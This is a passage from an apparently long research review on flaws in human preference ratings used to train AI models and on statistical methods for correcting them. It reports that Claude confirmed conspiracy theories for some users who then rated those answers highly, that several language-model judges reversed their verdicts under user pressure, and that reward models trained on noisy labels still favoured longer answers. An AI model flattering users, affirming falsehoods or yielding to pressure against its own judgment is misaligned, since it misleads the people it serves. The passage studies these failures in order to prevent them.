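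The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations, first where a distortion seemed possible and then where the user's words suggested that it had happened:

| What the conversation could distort | Distortion possible | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
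| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The bottom row includes users who sent a message Claude had written and then came back with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The top row includes users who adopted a conspiracy theory Claude had confirmed. Some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still believed the theory. A bad outcome seems to lower the rating only if the user recognises it as bad before rating. Similarly, the learners who watched the faulty physics video felt they had understood the topic, so they had no reason to complain.

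The ratings in the last column are low partly because the system used regret as one of the signs to identify these conversations. The study also didn't follow the same people from an early rating to a later one. And a conversation that could distort someone's actions may still help them. For example, a shy person who asks for the exact words of an apology may be glad of them a year later. Even so, the top row shows that users who had apparently come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the answers that misled them.

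Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't have to determine how a chatbot behaves. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out distorting answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The chosen answers were about as likely to be distorting as the rest. Users seemed to prefer distorting answers, and although this reward model didn't favour them, it didn't make them less common either.

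### Secretly swapped choices

A rater might also approve of an answer without having much of a preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if their choice was swapped for the answer they had rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, as paid raters do for developers. After half of the choices, a new page presented an answer as the one they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

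Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. The other 91% of swaps went unnoticed or at least unreported, compared with 87% in a well-known earlier experiment in which researchers swapped photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant then saw the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

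It is tempting to conclude that people had no real preference in 91% of cases. But someone with a clear preference can miss a swap because she reads the page carelessly or trusts the site to show the right answer. She may also notice and not bother to complain. Nine participants who never objected described the swaps correctly in a questionnaire afterwards. The reasons people gave also suggest that many remembered their original choice:

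| Explanation after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Fits the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the answer the person had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

In the second row, people seem to have kept the reasons for their first choice in mind without noticing that the text had changed. The third row is the best evidence for weak preferences, but it isn't conclusive, because the page asked what was good about an answer, and people can usually find some merit in an answer they like less.

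A better way to tell the two explanations apart would be to show people both answers again a few days later, with their positions reversed. People who had a preference but missed the swap would usually repeat their first choice, while those with no preference would choose each answer about half the time. Wu did not run this test.

The experiment shows that raters are unlikely to catch a recording error, even when they have to explain their choices. The 91% is not an error rate for the data that developers collect, because a normal rating site records the first choice and nobody swaps it. But recording errors do happen, and Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings. The bug went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

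Developers sometimes use chatbots as raters instead of people. Wu told 15 language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. But when a user correctly stated the model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. This seems a worse weakness than accepting a false claim about its choice, because the model changes its verdict to suit the user. Newer models may resist better.

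### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also measured the effect of wrongly recorded choices. The data were 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, each labeled with the answer a rater preferred. Wu swapped the labels on a random share of the pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell much more slowly. For the small model, the results were:

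| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that differ from those of the model trained on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu treats this as a failure of accuracy as a measure, because developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. That is partly right, but random swaps should also do less damage to accuracy than to score gaps. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and a share s of the labels is swapped, the data will show A winning with probability

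½ + (1 − 2s)(P − ½)

With P = 73% and a quarter of the labels swapped at random, A still wins 61.5% of the time. The log-odds fall by about half, from 0.99 to 0.47, but the order is unchanged. As long as the errors are random and fewer than half of the labels are wrong, enough data will still rank the answers correctly.

With limited data, chance affects the results more when the gaps are smaller. With 10% of the labels swapped, the small model's verdict changed on 11% of pairs. About 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Training the same model twice on the original labels would probably also produce some disagreement, so the swaps probably don't account for all of the 11%.

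The original labels also contained many errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants agreed with the labels 56% of the time. Wu infers from the 63% that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. But if two people have the same preferences and make independent errors equally often, 63% agreement means that each is wrong about a quarter of the time. Differences in taste would lower that estimate.

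### Errors on close pairs

The damage was much worse when the wrong labels were concentrated on pairs with close scores. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly eliminated the score difference between preferred and rejected answers. The small model's ranking of the two answers changed on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps changed the ranking on 23% of test pairs.

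Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to how surprising each label is. When the preferred answer is already 3 points ahead, the adjustment is only about a tenth as large as when the two are level, so close pairs continue to shape the scores after clear ones have stopped mattering. This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on a clear pair is very surprising and should produce a large adjustment in the wrong direction. Perhaps the many correct labels on fairly clear pairs counteract such errors, while close pairs have few correct labels to counteract theirs.

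Wu also reversed every label in the group, so the data consistently favoured the wrong answer, as they would with a bias that all raters share. Random errors on close pairs would do less harm. Wu expects real errors to concentrate on close pairs because the language models accepted a false claim about their choice more often when their preference was weak. The reported results of the human experiment don't show whether people did the same.

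Two answers may look close only because raters missed an important difference, as with the lectures in Xing's model. Errors on such pairs are serious and likely to be biased in one direction. Wu cites a 2026 analysis in which Itai Shapira and colleagues find that training on human ratings can amplify flattery when raters are biased towards it.

Wu also used the reward models to choose between answers, as the lecture site at the start of this section chose between lectures. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The model trained on the original labels then scored the picks, which is an imperfect measure because those labels were themselves imperfect. By this measure, the picks of the model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than answers chosen at random.

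Those labels contained no information about what people preferred, yet the model trained on them tended to give longer answers higher scores. The scores it gave its picks also rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen constant improvement.

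## Methods for estimating deliberated preferences from cheap data

To correct a bias that most raters share, a system needs something besides more quick ratings, such as a few slow judgments, the time each choice took, a model of the bias or a better question.

### A few slow ratings to correct many quick ones

Consider again two lectures, one accurate and truly better by 0.2 stars, the other inaccurate but with an engaging speaker who adds 0.3 stars to its quick ratings. A site asks 10,000 viewers to rate both quickly, and on average they put the accurate lecture 0.10 stars behind. The site then picks 100 of these viewers at random and pays them to check the sources and rate both lectures again. They now put the accurate lecture 0.14 stars ahead. But their own quick ratings had put it 0.17 stars behind, so by chance these 100 people liked it a little less than viewers in general do. The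 site can allow for this:

estimate = slow average + λ × (quick average of all viewers − quick average of the 100)

With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 0.14 + 0.7 × (−0.10 + 0.17), or about 0.19. The bias of 0.3 is in both quick averages, so it cancels. Because the site chose the 100 at random, the two quick averages differ only by chance. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed λ, and the quick ratings affect only its precision.

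This is the simplest case of a method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method combines plentiful but unreliable predictions with a small amount of trusted data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses it to reduce the number of human ratings that evaluations need. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula.

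The best λ is the slope of a line that predicts slow ratings from quick ones. If the correlation between the two is ρ and the site has a very large number of quick ratings, this λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.7 that is 0.51, so 100 slow ratings combined with the quick ones give as precise an estimate as 100/0.51 = 196 slow ratings alone. Setting λ to 1 is simpler but riskier. If quick and slow ratings vary equally, it multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which increases the variance when ρ is below 0.5.

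| Correlation | What 100 slow ratings are worth, best λ | What they are worth, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.7 is plausible in some settings, since MovieLens members' guesses correlated 0.69 with their later ratings. Short observations of teachers and others correlated 0.39 with later outcomes. At that correlation, adding many quick ratings to 100 slow ones would give an estimate only as precise as one from 118 slow ratings alone.

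In the lecture example, suppose viewers' slow verdicts on the gap between the two lectures vary with a standard deviation of one star. The 100 slow ratings alone would then put the lectures in the right order 97.7% of the time. Adding the quick ratings raises this to 99.7% if the correlation between quick and slow verdicts is 0.7. The 10,000 quick ratings alone would almost never put the lectures in the right order.

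Whether quick ratings are worth collecting depends on how strongly they correlate with the slow ones. Collecting 10,000 quick ratings at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. If the correlation is 0.7, they replace 94 slow ratings, which would take 470 hours at five hours each. They replace only about four, or 20 hours of slow rating, if the correlation is 0.2. Many sites already have quick ratings, so they can get even a small gain without collecting more.

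If the site has to estimate λ from the same few slow ratings, the method can give less accurate results than the slow ratings alone. Mani and colleagues prove that it is certain to improve on them only in large samples, although earlier researchers had suggested that it always does. With n slow ratings and bell-shaped data, the correlation between quick and slow ratings must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help, which is 0.10 for 100 slow ratings and 0.35 for 10. They also tested the method on predictions of protein structure that correlated 0.81 with the truth. With 20 trusted labels, the confidence intervals from the simplest version contained the right answer only 87% of the time, because that version ignores the uncertainty in λ. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels a study needs, and includes a warning that researchers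 who count predictions as trusted labels will plan for too few trusted labels.

Choosing viewers at random matters more than any of these refinements, because volunteers would probably care unusually strongly about accuracy. The method estimates averages, so a site with 10,000 lectures couldn't practically apply it to every pair. It could check 100 randomly chosen lectures with engaging speakers, estimate how much quick ratings overrate them on average, and subtract that amount from the score of every lecture with an engaging speaker. That would correct the group's average but leave errors in the scores of individual lectures, because viewers overrate some far more than others.

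### What response times add

Sites can record how long people take to choose at almost no cost. In the diffusion model, with drift v (the utility gap) and threshold a, the average time is (a/v) × tanh(va). If each choice of lecture A scores +1 and each choice of B scores −1, the average score is tanh(va), so

average score / average time = v/a

With v = 0.5 and a = 1, the viewer chooses A 73% of the time, which gives an average score of 0.46. Her average time is 0.92, and 0.46/0.92 = 0.5.

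The ratio v/a helps to separate how much someone cares (v) from how carefully she chooses (her threshold, a), which choices alone can't do. The log-odds of choosing A are 2va. If a viewer's threshold rises from 1 to 2 while v stays at 0.5, her log-odds double from 1 to 2, but the ratio halves from 0.5 to 0.25. Multiplying the log-odds by the ratio and dividing by 2 gives v², which is 0.25 in both cases. This calculation assumes that evidence is equally noisy for everyone.

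Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a = 1, a viewer chooses the better lecture 99.8% of the time if v is 3 and 99.995% if v is 5. A hundred choices would rarely distinguish these cases, but her average response time falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Response times were also more informative in Xing's data on tilted bars, where a single choice carried 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference between the bars and the response time carried 0.035 bits. Even 0.035 bits is very little, so a system would need many timed choices.

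*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the ratio to find a person's favourite option within a limited time. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices, this method made fewer mistakes than methods that used only choices. But the researchers simulated the choices from the diffusion model after fitting it to each participant, so the result shows how much response times would help if the model were true.

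The ratio requires an estimate of the average time for each pair, but most pairs in a chatbot dataset appear only once. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a training method that tolerates errors in this estimate. The method starts with a rough guess at the utility gap from choices alone, then corrects it with the recorded times. Suppose the true gap is 0.5, the rough guess is 0.45 and the estimated average time is 10% too high. Dividing the average score by the estimated time would give 0.455. The method gives 0.495, because its error is proportional to the product of the two initial errors.

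Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to models other than the diffusion model, and *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models using response times as a sign of how strongly raters prefer one answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater a separate drift, which could help when viewers disagree. If half of the viewers choose lecture A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, their pooled choices split evenly, just as they would if every viewer were indifferent. But with a = 1, the viewers who disagree take 0.73 units of time on average, compared with 1 for indifferent viewers.

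### Inferring a preference without a model of the noise

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that response times can sometimes reveal a preference even if nobody knows the shape of the noise. Suppose a viewer feels that lecture A is better than lecture B by 1 point on 60% of occasions, and that B is better by 2 points on the other 40%. She usually chooses A, but on average she prefers B by 0.2 points. An observer who saw only her choices would wrongly conclude that she prefers A. Her response times would give the observer reason to doubt this, because people choose faster when the difference feels larger, so she would choose B faster than A.

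Let p be the share of occasions on which she chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of her A choices and B choices that take no longer than t. The theorem states that A has at least as much utility as B if

F_B(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_A(t) for every t

The experiment that repeated each gamble eleven times relied on this condition, which requires that B not be the more frequent choice under any time limit. The condition fails in the example because the choices of B come first, so the observer should draw no conclusion.

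If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two lectures that a viewer has never compared. Suppose she chooses lecture C over A 75% of the time. The gap she feels in favor of C is then below zero 25% of the time, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average another 25% of the time. She chooses C fastest on those occasions, which make up a third of her choices of C. The slowest choice in that third therefore shows how long she takes when the gap is exactly twice its average. If the corresponding time for C against B is shorter, the average gap between C and B is larger than the one between C and A, so she prefers A to B.

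Instead of assuming a particular shape for the noise, the theorem assumes that people choose faster when they feel a larger difference between the options, and that the noise averages to zero. The second assumption does not remove systematic bias, so a consistent tendency to favor engaging speakers still counts as a preference.

### Distraction, reading speed and head starts

Response times also introduce errors. If a viewer takes two seconds over each of ten choices, but a phone call adds a minute to one of them, her average rises from two seconds to eight and the estimated gap falls to a quarter of its true size. The 2024 bandit paper acknowledges that this could be a problem with paid online raters, whose attention varies, and suggests eye tracking.

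Reading time is harder to deal with because it varies with the item. Suppose a rater's preference gap is 0.5 between two short answers and 1 between two long ones, with a threshold of 1, and the long answers take two extra units of time to read. The ratio is 0.5 for the short pair but only 0.28 for the long one, so her stronger preference looks weaker. Adding raters would not fix this, because the same error would affect their ratios too. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text. Small errors in the assumed reading time hardly affect their method, but the reading times of a one-line answer and a full page differ by more than a small amount.

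The ratio also fails to correct for a head start. The hurried viewer with a head start for the worse lecture chooses the better one only 45.5% of the time and takes 0.82 units on average. The ratio is therefore −0.11, and the worse lecture still ranks first. With a neutral start, however, the diffusion model predicts that choices of either lecture will be equally fast, so unusually fast choices of one suggest a head start, which a fuller model could correct for. If the engaging speaker instead counts as evidence throughout the decision, the drift itself is wrong and the response times look normal.

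### Modelling the bias

Systems can also use a model of the mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. In one of its examples, a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop he passes on the way. A program that allows for temptation can infer that he may have preferred the café all along. It can also learn from a man who takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop, whereas a program that assumes people choose with random noise would treat the detour as an error.

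In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues model context effects such as the attraction effect. Someone buying petrol may have only a rough idea of what each can is worth, but she can easily see that the small can costs less than the decoy of the same size, which is some evidence that the small can is a good deal. In the model, people estimate each option's utility with random error, compare the options attribute by attribute with occasional mistakes, and choose the option with the highest expected utility given those estimates and comparisons. A decoy can therefore change their choices without changing their utilities. The exact calculation takes too long, so the researchers trained two neural networks on simulated choices to approximate it.

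The model predicted new choices better than the Bradley-Terry model in all four datasets tested, but only by about 1% to 6% on the usual measure of error. The improvement in the inferred utilities was much larger. In one dataset, people had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means the same order, the Bradley-Terry scores agreed with these rankings at 0.16 and the new model's at 0.62. If there were no ties, this means they ordered 58% and 81% of pairs correctly. A version that predicted the choices better agreed with the rankings slightly less, at 0.53. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has found the right utilities.

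This is encouraging, though the rankings were not especially deliberate judgments. De Peuter and colleagues also guided the model with prior knowledge about plausible settings, which they report was essential to the result, so some of the gain may come from that guidance. The model needs a list of each option's attributes and a fixed number of options, and it doesn't yet describe how people read a chatbot's answers.

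### A separate β for each comparison

Giving each comparison its own β can correct some biases that no single β can. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of D at which β reaches one half and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 throughout, the biased answer's best-fitting score is 1.1 points higher. With these separate values, the correct answer leads by 3.6.

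The researchers tested this on questions that people tend to get wrong because of known biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. They used simulated raters set to favour the biased answer three times out of four. On about 29,000 test cases, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed β reduced this to 1.8%, while training with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%. The method worked only where the judging model could identify the bias. For 21 types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four types that it identified little better than chance, the gain was at most one percentage point.

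It is unclear how much the raters contributed to this success. Every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, and the method discounts a label when the judging model classifies the chosen answer as biased. The model's judgments therefore largely determine which labels count, and a developer could have used the model to pick the better answer directly. If viewers were comparing two lectures with no correct ranking, the same procedure might replace their taste with the model's judgments. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have long documented errors.

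### Ratings after the consequences

A developer can instead ask for the rating later, when the rater knows more. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) studied this approach with chatbots that give advice on products, restaurants and online courses. A user who rates the advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by making her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, the user rates the advice after seeing a simulation of what would happen if she followed it. For example, she might see that the recommended course never covers the subject she needs. Chatbots trained on these hindsight ratings served users' goals better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

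This method assumes that people can judge an outcome once they see it, even if they couldn't predict it. That assumption seems right for a missing feature in a television. It is less safe for false beliefs, since most of the Claude users who adopted a conspiracy theory apparently never saw anything wrong. A simulation also helps only if it includes the relevant fault. If a program fails to detect that a lecture is inaccurate, it can't simulate a student discovering the error. Asking users after they have experienced the real consequences avoids this problem, but a site may have to wait months, and many users will never reply.

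When people face temptation, it may be better to ask them before they choose than after. Milli considers questions about menus, such as whether someone would rather choose from fruit alone or from fruit and crisps. Someone who prefers not to have the crisps available probably expects to be tempted by them. Milli proves that enough such comparisons recover people's preferences before temptation, provided that they foresee the temptation correctly. People who don't foresee it, such as someone who always believes she will watch only one more video, will give the wrong answers.

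Asking people for another quick rating of the same item takes little time and can make the quick ratings a more useful supplement to slow ones. Suppose half the variance in quick ratings is random error, and their correlation with slow ratings is 0.5. Using the quick ratings then makes 100 slow ratings as informative as 133 would be alone. Averaging two quick ratings per person raises this to 150, and averaging a great many would bring it close to 200. More repetitions couldn't raise it above 200, because the remaining disagreement between quick and slow ratings isn't random error.

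### Using one strong signal to interpret weaker ones

Some reactions show much more clearly than others whether a user values a tweet. Twitter users could press "See less often" on a tweet, and Milli assumed that nobody does so for a tweet they value. Milli aimed to use this signal as an anchor to work out what clicks, replies and other reactions mean.

The simplest version uses tweets marked "See less often" to estimate how often people click on tweets they don't value. Suppose people click on 20% of the marked tweets and 30% of all tweets, and that they value half of all tweets. They must then click on 40% of the tweets they value, so a clicked tweet has a 67% chance of being valued. But people often open a tweet before deciding that they dislike it, which can make the click rate on marked tweets too high an estimate. If they had clicked on 70% of the marked tweets, the same calculation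 would give an impossible click rate of −10% for the tweets they value.

Something like this happened with the real data, which covered three days of notifications to millions of users. The simple version gave most reactions a probability of zero. Milli then added links to the model to represent the fact that people are more likely to press the button after opening a tweet:

| Reaction | Probability that the user values the tweet, without the added links | With them |
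|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watches the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replies | 57% | 93% |
| Favourites the tweet | 67% | 95% |
| Looks at it for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

The second set of estimates looks more sensible, but Milli chose the second model for that reason. Milli compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had selected, and the figures also depend on the assumption that users valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. If the algorithm had learned to select tweets that hold people's attention, the model would treat attention as evidence of value. Milli acknowledges this problem for clicks. It could also explain the 99% estimate for looking at a tweet for over 20 seconds, which is hard to believe because people also linger over things that annoy them. Comparing the estimates with users'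 survey answers, as Milli recommends, would be a better test.

The choice of anchor matters too. Some users favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so favouriting is a weaker positive signal than it looks. "See less often" is probably a safer anchor, though people may press it in a moment of irritation.

### Costs and remaining biases

The methods differ most in whether they bring in any new evidence about the bias. The inaccurate lecture with the engaging speaker is a useful test:

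| Method | Main extra cost | Does it correct the speaker's advantage? | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few slow ratings | Hours per rating | Yes, on average | Errors that slow ratings share |
| Response times | Almost nothing | No | Any bias that feels like a preference |
| Model of context effects | A list of attributes, and computing | No | Every bias outside the model |
| Separate β for each comparison | A language model's verdict on each choice | Only if the judge recognises it | The judge's own biases |
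| Ratings after consequences | A simulation, or a long wait | If the consequences expose the errors | Harm that the rater never notices |
| One strong signal as an anchor | Designing and checking the model | Only if viewers find the errors and report them | Biases in the anchor |

A site can combine these methods. Prediction-powered inference works with any predictor, so the site could replace the quick ratings in the formula with the output of a model that allows for response times, context effects or likely biases. If this raised the correlation with slow ratings from 0.5 to 0.7, every 100 slow ratings would estimate the average as precisely as 196 slow ratings alone, instead of 133. If the model were wrong, the slow ratings would still keep the average right. The site should build the model with one set of slow ratings and make the correction with another, since a model will look more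 accurate than it is on the ratings used to build it.
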